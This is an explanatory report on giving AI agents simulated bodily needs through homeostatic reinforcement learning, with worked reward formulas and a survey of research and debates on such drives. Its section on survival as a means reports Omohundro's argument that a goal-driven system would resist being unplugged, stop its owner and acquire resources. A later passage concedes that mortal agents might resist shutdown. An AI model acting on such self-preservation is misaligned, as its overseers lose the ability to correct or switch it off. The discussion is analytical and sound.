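# Giving AI biological-like drives through a simulated body, and whether those drives generalise

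## What is a biological-like drive in an AI, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

A biological-like drive in an artificial intelligence is a built-in source of reward or penalty tied to a need of a simulated body. Researchers give a program a figure in a virtual world, let that figure run short of food, water or warmth, and train the program until it acts to correct the shortage. They draw on physiology, machine learning and cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Loosely, a drive generalises if the behaviour it produced in one setting also appears in another, such as a rearranged map, a world where the food looks different, or a task that involves no body. This definition covers several claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

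### A creature with three gauges

One example is a creature in a simulated meadow. The program that controls it is an agent, meaning it observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many times a second, it receives an image of the meadow and three numbers, for energy, water and body temperature, and returns an action such as stepping forward, turning, eating or drinking. Energy and water fall over time, and temperature falls at night. Red berries restore energy, a pond restores water and a sun-warmed rock restores heat. The creature dies if any of the three numbers leaves its permitted range.

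The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby called such quantities essential variables and defined survival as keeping them within bounds. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) applies this definition to AI. The best value of an essential variable is its set point, and homeostasis means keeping the variables near their set points. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state, which the creature does through three extra numbers in its inputs. Lee and colleagues also require that the internal variables follow their own dynamics. Night air cools the creature only through a boundary such as skin, so body temperature and air temperature are separate variables.

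At first the creature moves at random, because its policy, the network's mapping from observations to actions, contains nothing useful yet. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error so that actions that led to a numerical reward become more frequent. The reward function determines how much reward each event brings. In standard reinforcement learning, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the designer decides this function in advance. A coin might always bring ten points, for example. The creature's drive is a different reward function, which rewards movement towards a set point and penalises movement away from it. Under this rule, eating a berry brings a large reward when the creature is starving and a negative one when it is overfed.

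The variables behind a drive don't have to imitate a biological body. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) lists strain on a robot's motors, heat load and even internal uncertainty as candidates. All three describe whether the agent is in working order, which is separate from how well it does its task.

*EVAAA*, a three-dimensional survival world that Sungwoo Lee and colleagues presented in 2025, has agents much like the meadow creature. They must keep satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage within bounds, and they perceive the world through vision, smell, a temperature sense and collisions. They train through four levels of rising difficulty, which add obstacles and predators among other things, and then face conditions they have never met in separate test worlds. According to AlphaGalileo's press release on the work, *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and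 Adaptive AI*, the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of consciousness, since ordinary robots also monitor their batteries.

### From the homeostat to *Creatures*

Ashby built the idea in hardware with his homeostat, which he finished in March 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital in England. It consisted of four interconnected bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force, each with a swinging magnet on top. The angle of each magnet served as an essential variable. While all four magnets stayed near the centre, the wiring stayed the same. When one swung too far, a stepping switch repeatedly changed that unit's wiring at random until the whole machine settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, the magnets swung out of bounds and the search began again. The homeostat could adapt to new conditions this way, but only after a magnet had already gone out of bounds.

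The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory describes motivation as a set of tanks that leak and need refilling. He tried it out on a simulated steam vehicle that, like an animal, roams an island looking for fuel and water while avoiding damage. Dörner also gave it needs for certainty, competence and the company of others. The vehicle chooses which need to act on based on how empty each tank is and how likely it is to succeed in filling it. If it is moderately low on water and next to a spring, it may refill there before starting a long search for fuel.

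In 1996 the idea appeared in a commercial computer game, *Creatures*, by the British programmer Steve Grand. Players raised furry animals called Norns, each with a brain of about a thousand simulated neurons and a simulated body chemistry in which hunger, pain and boredom were chemical levels. A fall in one of these levels released a second chemical that made the Norn more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a rise released one that made it less likely to. These are drives in the same sense as the meadow creature's. The homeostat, Dörner's vehicle and the Norns all kept adjusting for as long as they ran. Developers of present-day agents often stop the learning at some point, and what the agent has learned by then matters a great deal.

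### Drive, motive and skill

Suppose the creature has trained for several million steps and now lives comfortably. The drive is in the reward function, in code that the designers wrote and can read. The skills are in the network: walking round boulders, telling berries from leaves, finding the way back to the pond. The network also holds something harder to pin down, the learned motive, which is whatever the creature's behaviour steadily brings about when circumstances vary. (The word implies nothing about feelings.)

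The designers hoped for a motive like "keep energy near its set point". But "eat red things when the energy reading is low" would have earned exactly the same reward in the meadow, and "walk from the bushes to the pond to the rock and round again" would have earned nearly the same if the circuit took about as long as the gauges took to run down. Training cannot select the intended motive over these others because, as *Models Don't "Get Reward"* explains, reward selects for any computation that leads to it. For example, a video-game agent that always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The difference between such motives is invisible and harmless until the surroundings change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that near-identical behaviour in training can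 lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

If the creature dies in a new place, the fault may lie in its motive or in its knowledge. If it searched unfamiliar plants for food because it was hungry and ate a poisonous one, the motive carried over but the knowledge of food did not. If it walked past ripe yellow fruit to gather red pebbles, it could move and see well but had the wrong motive. Survival time, the obvious measure, does not distinguish these cases. It can also hide a wrong motive, because a creature that merely likes red things will survive well in any world where the food happens to be red.

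### What happens when learning stops

When developers freeze a policy, they stop updating the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it does). They may still run the reward function and log its output, but this no longer affects the agent. The agent can still respond to thirst, because the gauge readings are inputs to the network. But if its motive was slightly off when the weights were frozen, reward can no longer correct it.

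A frozen policy also depends on the world it was trained in. Yoshida and colleagues explain that most agents of this type start with no explicit model of how their body and surroundings work or where the resources are. They have to infer all of this from experience, and it shapes the policy only implicitly. Nobody can therefore adapt a policy trained in a meadow to a desert by editing a stored description of its surroundings.

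An agent that keeps learning is different. If it is placed in a desert where only yellow fruit is edible and bites one by accident, its energy rises, the reward function registers the gain, and the training algorithm makes another bite more likely. Within a few days the agent may forage well, if it survives. This success reveals little about its old motive, because the drive has produced a new habit through further training. To test whether the old motive carried over, an experimenter has to freeze the policy or look at the first few hours, before new rewards have had much effect.

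A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour if it has a working memory. A creature controlled by such a network might register that yellow fruit raised its energy reading and go back for more. That would be quite good evidence of a motive tied to the energy reading, since nothing in its training had favoured yellow fruit.

### How far is the move?

The smallest change is a new layout, in which the meadow stays the same but the pond moves from the east to the west. A creature that has only memorised a route will walk to where the pond used to be, while one whose motive has carried over will search when its water runs low, drink when it finds the pond, and leave once its water reading has recovered. A sharper test keeps the surroundings fixed and changes only the body. The creature starts midway between the berries and the pond, once with low energy and once with low water.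 If it heads for the berries in the first trial and the pond in the second, the difference must come from its gauges. AlphaGalileo describes a task of this kind in *EVAAA*, in which agents choose between competing resources according to their current needs, and another in which they must weigh a resource against the risk of injury. However, a creature that eats red things when its energy is low would also pass the berry-and-pond test, so neither that test nor a new layout can distinguish a motive about energy from a motive about red.

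Moving the agent to a new world can test whether its drive generalises. The body and its needs stay the same while the surroundings change, for example from a meadow with red berries and a pond to a desert with yellow fruit and a spring that looks nothing like the pond. Lee and colleagues give a reason for optimism about this case. They call the internal state a "universal and valuable context", universal because it gives the agent consistent information however much the outside world changes. Low energy means the same thing in a desert as in a meadow, but what the agent learned to do about it may not carry over. If the network has only ever connected low energy with red berries, the signal won't help it in the desert. If the drive generalises, the agent should respond to its internal state even when the familiar cues are gone. When low on energy, it should try unfamiliar things, return to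 whatever raised its energy, and stop when it has had enough. The agent might do all this and starve because the desert is harsh, but its drive would still have generalised.

The furthest a drive could generalise is to tasks that involve no body. The creature's own network cannot do such tasks, since it accepts only images and gauge readings and returns only movements. In practice the candidates are language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text, which can both control a simulated body and answer letters. The drive as written does not carry over, because there is no energy level for the reward function to use, and foraging skills are useless. A motive could carry over only in a different form. A model trained to keep a simulated body alive might later protect its own running process, hoard computing time, or, more desirably, stop gathering resources once it has enough.

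Observing one of these behaviours in a model would be weak evidence that the drive had generalised. The experimenter also needs a control, which is the same model given the same amount of training, but with a simulated body whose gauges did not affect reward. If the control protects its process just as often, the drive was not the cause.

### Survival as a means to something else

The twin might well do so, because self-preservation has another possible source. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-preservation, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He calls these tendencies "drives", which is confusing here because nobody writes them into a reward function. They are subgoals that a system adopts because they help with whatever goal it already has.

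In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that future scores very low by its goal. A system that picks the actions with the best expected score will therefore act to avoid being unplugged. If it predicts that its owner will keep trying, permanently stopping the owner becomes a subgoal, and a goal purely about chess includes no penalty for violence. The same reasoning leads the robot to acquire money and computing power, and to resist anyone who wants it to play checkers too, since that would mean less chess. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said this reasoning applies whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, as long as it takes the actions most likely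 to achieve its goal.

Philosophers have since disputed the step from "survival would help" to "the system will pursue survival". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds no better than even odds that it will make the choices that promote its own survival. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve itself first. Gallow does find a bias towards preserving one's present desires and towards keeping more choices open for later. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in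 the related claim that AI agents will pursue power, but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose goals are unknown, unless that agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

These objections weaken the claim that almost any AI will protect itself, but they apply less to the chess robot, because its goal is not chosen at random and an open-ended goal of winning games does require staying switched on. Gallow accepts that a trained system may well want to do the task it was trained for, but sets the point aside. So self-preservation of Omohundro's kind depends on the goal, on what else the system values, and on whether the system can foresee the consequences of being switched off. The meadow creature's reward function, by contrast, favours staying alive whether or not this serves any further purpose, and a set of reflexes that makes the creature eat when energy is low can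 satisfy it without any planning.

A drive and a means to some other goal can look the same from outside. AlphaGalileo mentions a planetary rover that suspends its work when its battery runs dangerously low. The developers may have included battery charge in the reward function, or they may have rewarded only survey results and the rover's planning software found that surveying required keeping the battery charged. It would be hard to tell which during the mission. The difference should appear when the survey is finished and no other task is waiting. A rover rewarded for battery charge will keep turning its panels to the sun, if its policy learned the motive its designers intended, while one rewarded only for survey results will have no further use for a full battery.

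## Why do some researchers want to give AI bodily needs?

A rover that plans well will keep its battery charged so that it can complete its surveys, even if its reward function doesn't include a need for charge. Researchers give several reasons for adding such needs anyway. Some want an agent that can decide what to do next without being told. Others want one that copes with unfamiliar surroundings and looks after the people it meets there, and a group in Cape Town wants to find out whether a machine can feel. All of them base their arguments about machines on living things, and each argument depends on a premise that its supporters have not yet tested.

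### Choosing what to do next

An ordinary agent needs somebody to give it goals. A delivery robot that has made its last delivery stands still until an instruction arrives, whereas a cat that has finished one thing soon gets hungry or cold and starts on another. Lee and colleagues, who published their framework for "interoceptive AI" as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026, want agents to be more like the cat. They call an agent autonomous if it chooses goals according to its needs, and adaptive if it survives in surroundings that keep changing. Animals do both by monitoring and regulating their internal state. Lee and colleagues think the function of this regulation matters rather than its biological material, so a program could have it too. If they are right, a suitable internal state should make a program more autonomous and adaptive.

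"The right kind" has a fairly exact meaning. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. Lee and colleagues split the state into an internal and an external part, with a boundary such as skin between them, and calculate the primary reward from what happens to the internal part. Their model for the division is the free energy principle, a theory of how living things resist disorder, which their co-author Karl Friston developed. It defines the separation like this:

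$$p(s) = p(s^I \mid s^B)\; p(s^E \mid s^B)\; p(s^B)$$

Here $s^I$, $s^E$ and $s^B$ are the states of the inside, the outside and the boundary. For example, once an observer knows the state of the skin, the weather gives no further information about body temperature.

Lee and colleagues hope that bodily needs will ease two old problems in machine learning. One is deciding when to explore and when to stick with what works. Programmers often encourage exploration by rewarding novelty, but a world that keeps changing always contains something new, so the agent may never settle. Fruit flies instead exploit particular patches of food when starved and range more widely when well fed. The other problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. If the internal state determined which part of a network was active, what an agent learned while cold might survive what it later learned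 while hungry. A robot could also use its internal state to look after itself. In AlphaGalileo's example, a robot with a damaged component learns to put less stress on it and to avoid routes where it has collided before.

The argument assumes that a deep network will use its internal state in these ways, which has not been tested. Lee and colleagues support the assumption with evidence from flies, nerves and earlier robots, but leave the details of how a deep network would balance exploring and exploiting to future work. They could try this in *EVAAA*, a survival world built by the same group. The flies' rule of falling back on what they know when hungry also seems to fail when an agent most needs help. It works in a familiar meadow, but in a desert, where a creature knows of no food, it means looking for red berries that aren't there.

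Such an agent also chooses its own goals only in a limited sense. It can switch from drinking to eating without an instruction, but its designers decided that water and energy would matter to it, and how much. Animals may have no more autonomy than this, since they don't choose to get hungry either. If the designers pick bad set points, the agent will autonomously pursue the wrong thing.

### From mortality to care

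In the early 1990s, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio helped introduce the idea that consciousness may rest on feelings like pain and hunger, according to Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026). In 2019, he and Kingson Man extended the idea to robots in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, argue that present AI systems cope badly when the world differs from their training and have no motive of their own to look after anyone. They propose to address both problems by making the agent vulnerable and mortal.

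Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent's sensors, limbs and even its policy to be parts of the simulated world, so that events in that world can alter them. For example, a damage counter might blur the agent's vision, or a low energy store might weaken its motors. In most simulations, the world can change what an agent sees but cannot damage its eyes, and an agent that dies restarts and continues training. The researchers also want there to be states from which the agent can never return, and for it to drift towards them unless it acts. They call these two conditions "being-in-the-world" and "being-towards-death", after phrases used by the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

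Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent in this position needs a drive to persist, because it has to work to avoid states it cannot return from. Persisting over a long life in an unpredictable world is easier with many options open. They measure this with empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. A dead agent has no empowerment, because everything it might do leads to the same state. To keep its options open as circumstances change, the agent needs to learn what causes what. If the bushes where it feeds burn down, a creature that has learned that fruit restores energy can look for fruit elsewhere, but one that has only learned to walk to the bushes is stuck. The researchers' case for generalisation is that this causal knowledge transfers to new surroundings.

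The argument extends to care because other agents can expand or limit an agent's options. When agents depend on one another enough, helping a partner stay capable also helps an agent stay capable itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further, arguing that a vulnerable agent never has perfect control even over its own body, so it cannot distinguish itself from the world just by checking what it controls. It may instead count as part of itself whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with, which could include a dependable partner. They call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

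Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a framework and ran no experiment of their own. Several steps in their argument look weaker individually than they do as part of the whole. For example, survival doesn't always require options. A limpet survives by clamping itself to a rock, and a simulated creature might do best by finding a safe corner and barely moving. They claim only that more empowerment goes with better survival on average, which is consistent with exceptions like these.

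The case that bodily needs would help AI generalise depends on the untested premise that pressure to stay alive produces causal knowledge rather than local habits. An agent can survive on habits in a single unchanging environment. Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that keep learning in an open-ended world, where habits fail often enough to make causal knowledge useful. Their argument gives little reason to expect generalisation from an agent that trains in one world and then has its weights frozen, even if its simulated body could die.

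A truly mortal agent cannot learn to avoid death by trial and error, because it gets no further trial after dying. It therefore needs an earlier warning. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the agent should predict how likely it is to avoid terminal states, and treat a fall in that likelihood as bad and a rise as good. If the predicted likelihood stays low and the agent cannot quickly raise it, the result is stress, which would be a signal to revise its policy or its model of the world.

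The link to care holds only while agents need each other. An agent strong enough to manage alone has no such reason to help, and Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that one agent's empowerment can come at another's expense. One of the experiments they cite as support also fits their account poorly. Shared vulnerability was not enough to make agents help a partner whose need they could observe. They helped only after the experimenters added the partner's need to the drive in the agents' own reward function.

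They also expect mortal agents to be safer, because an agent that has learned that mending a broken jar is harder than closing an open one should be wary of drastic, irreversible acts. They concede that an agent with a motive to persist might resist being shut down. They respond that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, but they do not demonstrate this.

### An agent that might feel

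Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, argues that feeling is the early warning a mortal creature needs. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes animals in a burning building. Breathing is normally automatic, but here the reflex no longer works because the air contains too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. Without feeling, the animals act more and more at random, and only the lucky ones escape. An animal that feels itself suffocating can notice whether each move makes things better or worse, and change course before it is too late. This is the desert problem again, but Solms and colleagues' answer differs from the flies' rule. In their account, the need itself guides the search for new responses when the old ones fail.

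The argument that a machine could feel has roughly three premises. The first is that feeling is the most basic form of consciousness, on which perception and thought depend. In a podcast interview, PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), Solms points out that damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma, while children born without a cortex still giggle when tickled. He admits that the giggling could be a reflex, but adds that patients report intense emotions when doctors stimulate the brainstem electrically. The view has supporters but no consensus; Cottier (2026), in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?*, attributes it to "some neuroscientists". Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient* announced a November 2026 debate between Solms and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Humphrey also puts feeling before thinking, but he locates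 experience in the cortex and restricts it to social animals with a developed sense of self.

The second premise, as Solms and colleagues describe it, is that a feeling registers a need as good or bad for the creature that has it, keeps that need distinct from other needs, and brings only the most pressing ones to the fore. The needs have to stay distinct because satisfying one does not satisfy another. In the interview, Solms imagines an animal that scores eight out of ten for both thirst and sleepiness. If it added these up to sixteen out of twenty, it could lower the total by sleeping, and would die of thirst.

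The third premise is that anything that performs this function really feels, whatever it is made of. This premise must be true for the project to succeed, and it is the hardest one to test.

The team's system is modest. In September 2025 Solms described a virtual agent with three needs in a grid world that passes through four seasons. Resources move with the seasons, and the agent can climb a hill to see its surroundings and work out which season it is in. It is not a language model, and Solms rates its intelligence below a zebrafish's. The agent has preferred states, predicts which plans will keep it in them, and tracks how confident it is in each plan, rather than learning from a reward function in the usual way. It attends to one need at a time and handles the others by fixed routines. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of the method,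 in which the agent plans partly to learn. The team is also developing a virtual-reality version of the world for people, who can report what they feel as they move through it.

Conscium, a company that partly funds the work and has Solms as an adviser, says he is working to build agents that "genuinely feel". In the 2025 interview, Solms described the agent as not yet conscious but expected it to pass some of the core tests for feeling within three to five years.

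One possible test of whether an artificial agent feels comes from animal research. Zebrafish that receive cocaine in one part of a tank come to prefer that part, although cocaine has no nutritional value, and many researchers infer that the fish like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave similarly. The agent gets only limited signals about its body, so a place with signals that used to indicate food could attract it even when no food is there. They do not report testing this. They also argue that passing would be weak evidence of feeling, since an unfeeling program with a faulty food sensor would pass too. They base their case on the mechanism behind the behaviour. In their view, an agent that has to infer its own needs, is uncertain about them and acts on that uncertainty has a point of view and can plausibly be said to feel.

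This makes the argument hard to check. In the interview, Solms said that if nobody could build such a system, the theory of feeling would be wrong. But if the mechanism is the evidence for feeling, anyone who builds it has confirmed the theory by definition. Solms and colleagues reply that we can only infer other minds, including those of other people. That is true, but the inference is much safer with other people because they have brains and bodies like ours. Lee and colleagues decline to draw the same conclusion from internal regulation, even though their framework has a lot in common with the Cape Town agent and their co-author Friston supplied the theory behind that agent.

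Anil Seth rejects the third premise more directly, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness is not primarily about what a system does. Seth has since written in *Nature*, with Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, that AI on silicon chips is unlikely ever to be conscious. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects that their definition of intelligence is so broad that it covers anything a system does, including any AI capacity that cognitive science can measure. If Fleming is right, no result from the grid world could be evidence for feeling on their view, just as none could be evidence against it on Solms's.

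Solms and colleagues quote Seth's concession that robots with real requirements for energy and physical integrity could have a real, non-biological homeostasis. This helps their case less than they suggest, because Seth was writing about physical robots, and the present agent is simulated. It "dies" when a program variable goes out of range, but the computer running it stays on. Solms wants machines to have "not artificial needs, actual needs", such as a power supply and undamaged parts, and plans to move the design into a robot once it works in simulation.

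### Does intelligence need a body?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the importance of bodies is easy to overstate. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which updates a series about AI that would learn by the same principles as the brain, he cites Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who was quadriplegic all his life and became an acclaimed poet and author. Byrnes mainly argues that if some aspect of having a body does turn out to matter, programmers can add it by giving the AI a virtual body, a robot body or simulated hormones.

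Nolan's example shows that intelligence doesn't require working limbs. It shows less about needs, because Nolan could still be hungry, cold or in pain, and was unusually dependent on other people. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' terms, this is a very vulnerable body. AI models with no body are a better example for Byrnes's side, and Fleming remarks on their "staggering advances in mathematics" in the weeks before December 2026. But mathematics has fixed rules, and Christov-Moore and colleagues are concerned with work such as eldercare, disaster response and space missions, where the rules change and the machine wears out. Even there, nobody has shown that an agent with needs does better than an equally capable one told to look after its equipment.

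The two sides hold similar views on virtual bodies. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose to do their research in simulation, and Lee and colleagues would apply their internal states to factories and financial models, which have no body in the ordinary sense. The two sides disagree mainly about when an agent should get a body. Byrnes treats the body as a component that programmers can add if it proves necessary. Christov-Moore and colleagues want vulnerability to shape an agent from the start, and warn that systems that become powerful before they are vulnerable may have motives alien to living things. Testing whether the timing matters would require comparing two agents with the same final body and the same amount of training, one given the body at the start and the other only towards the end.

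Byrnes agrees that built-in drives are indispensable. If programmers permanently set the reward to zero in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, it would make random moves for ever and never develop a sense of justice or friendship. Byrnes traces all human desires, including the noble ones, to a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. A future brain-like AI would also have a reward function, which its programmers could write however they liked. Byrnes worries that nobody yet knows what reward function would make the AI care whether people live or die.

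## How does a simulated body produce motivation?

A reward function for hunger can be written in one line, although we still don't have one that would make an AI care about people. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) introduced the hunger function to combine two theories that each explained half of how animals feed themselves. Reinforcement learning explained how an animal learns where to find food, but assumed that food is rewarding. Theories of homeostatic regulation explained why an animal eats when it is short of energy and stops when it is full, but assumed that it already knows which actions lead to a meal. The paper connected them with an idea the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943, that an outcome rewards an animal because it reduces a need. Researchers call the combined theory homeostatic reinforcement learning.

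### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory treats the state of a body as a point in space, with one axis for each essential variable. The set points together mark another point, and the drive, $D$, is the distance between the two. The reward for a step is the amount by which $D$ falls:

$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the level of variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $H_t$ is all the levels together. The modeller chooses the exponents $n$ and $m$. If both are 2, $D$ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Keramati and Gutkin call $D$ the "drive", but this report has so far used the word more broadly, for the whole rule that rewards the agent for lowering $D$.

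Suppose the meadow creature regulates only energy and water, both with a set point of 10. Its energy is 6 and its water is 9, so $D = \sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} = 4.12$. It eats berries worth 3 units of energy, which brings both levels to 9. $D$ falls to $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$, and the reward is the difference, 2.71. If the creature eats the same berries when its energy is 9 and its water is 10, its energy overshoots to 12, $D$ rises from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1. The reward therefore discourages overeating without a separate rule against it.

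Thirst also makes the meal less rewarding. At energy 6 and water 4, the meal reduces $D$ only from 7.21 to 6.08, a reward of 1.13, because most of the distance is now due to water. Similarly, thirst weakens animals' responses for food, and hunger suppresses their sexual behaviour. The formula also makes the creature cautious. At energy 6 and water 9, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 1.89, while a coin flip between nothing and 4 units gives 1.56 on average.

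A starving animal will work harder for food than a slightly hungry one, but straight-line distance doesn't capture this difference. If the creature's water is at its set point, a meal of 3 units gives a reward of 3 whether the creature's energy is 6 or 2. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, therefore choose exponents with $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, for example, the same meal gives a reward of 15 at energy 6 and 39 at energy 2, and thirst still lowers the reward.

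A simulator can compute this reward from the true change in the gauges, but animals probably cannot, because digestion is slow and dopamine neurons respond to food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much $D$ will fall. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like a source of energy but doesn't supply any.

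One way to model overeating of very tasty food is to add a bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion. If $D$ is the squared deviation of a single variable, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the energy in a portion. For example, a bonus of 6 on a 3-unit meal would raise the creature's energy target from 10 to 11. A programmer who adds a small extra reward for eating, perhaps to speed up early training, also raises the set point in this way.

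### Why maximising reward means staying near the set points

The reward pays only for improvement, so it is not obvious that an agent chasing it will keep its body in good order. It might let itself get hungry for the pleasure of eating. The reason it doesn't lies in discounting. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the discounted total is

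$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

$D_1$ appears twice, once with a factor of $-1$ and once with $+\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. $D_2$ appears with $-\gamma$ and $+\gamma^2$, which leaves $-\gamma(1-\gamma)D_2$, and so on down the line. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\big)$$

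The agent can't change $D_0$, the drive it starts with, so it can increase the total only by shrinking the bracket, which is the discounted sum of all later deviations. Making itself hungry in order to eat lowers the total, because the penalty comes first and the later reward, which would otherwise cancel it, is discounted.

The argument fails without discounting. If $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate drive values cancel and the total reward is the first drive minus the last. A creature that nearly starves and then recovers would score as well as one that ate regularly. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future.

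Because the agent maximises a sum over time, it can also learn to act before anything is wrong, which older feedback theories had trouble explaining. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, apparently in preparation for the usual cooling. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early causes a small deviation in temperature but prevents a larger one later.

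In the peer reviews that eLife published, a reviewer writing as the originator of the free energy principle was unimpressed by the equivalence, calling the use of optimal control for homeostasis "a little self-evident". The reviewer thought it was harder to explain why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control in the first place. The algebra is indeed short, but the choice of reward doesn't seem arbitrary. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) starts from a much more general problem, in which an agent keeps a running stock of something and has an objective that depends on where that stock ends up, and arrives at precisely the reward that Keramati and Gutkin had designed by hand. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) adds some practical support. It compared several homeostatic rewards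 from earlier studies, using agents that had to control their own movements, and rewards based on the change in $D$ performed best.

### A body that runs down by itself

In the original model, the body changes only when the agent does something. A creature that reached its set points could lie down and stay perfect for ever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, removed this convenience and also let time run continuously. Their equation for the agent's whole situation, inside and out, is

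$$d\zeta = f(\zeta, u, t)\,dt + g(\zeta, t)\,dS$$

where $\zeta$ combines the state of the body with the surroundings in view, $u$ is the effect of the agent's action, and $S$ is a random process. The function $f$ covers metabolism, the results of the agent's own behaviour, and slow changes such as nightfall or ageing, while $g$ covers accidents, weather and other agents. The agent starts out knowing none of these functions. If it does nothing, its levels drift away from the set points.

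The earlier result survives the change. If the reward at each instant is the rate at which $D$ is falling, integration by parts gives

$$\int_0^\infty \gamma^t\Big(-\frac{dD}{dt}\Big)dt = D(0) - \ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\int_0^\infty \gamma^t D(t)\,dt$$

and for $\gamma$ close to 1, the factor $\ln(1/\gamma)$ is nearly the same as $1-\gamma$.

Continuous time does call for a different learning method. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, becomes unreliable when the steps are very short, since a single tiny step hardly affects anything. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation instead:

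$$-\ln(\gamma)\,J^*(\zeta) = \min_a \Big[\, D(\zeta, u_a) + \frac{\partial J^*}{\partial \zeta}\cdot f(\zeta, u_a) \Big]$$

$J^*$ is the total discounted deviation the agent can expect if it behaves as well as possible. For each action $a$, the bracket adds the discomfort of the next moment to the rate at which the action changes $J^*$, and the agent picks the action with the smallest sum. Neural networks approximate the unknown functions. The test world was a closed square with two hidden resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, consume or rest, and muscle fatigue and lack of sleep could each stop it moving. It learned to regulate both resources.

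This kind of fatigue creates a feedback loop, because an agent that neglects its body becomes less able to look after it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which rewards agents in proportion to how much $D$ falls, calls this loop "vulnerability".

### Why the policy has to sense the body

The programmer computes the reward from the gauges, but this alone does not let the agent respond to them. Suppose the creature's network received only the image of the meadow. When the creature reached a bush of berries, the image would not show whether eating would earn 2.71 or −1. If the two outcomes were equally common, eating would earn about 0.85 on average, and training would teach the creature to eat whenever it saw berries, even though the reward favours keeping the gauges in balance.

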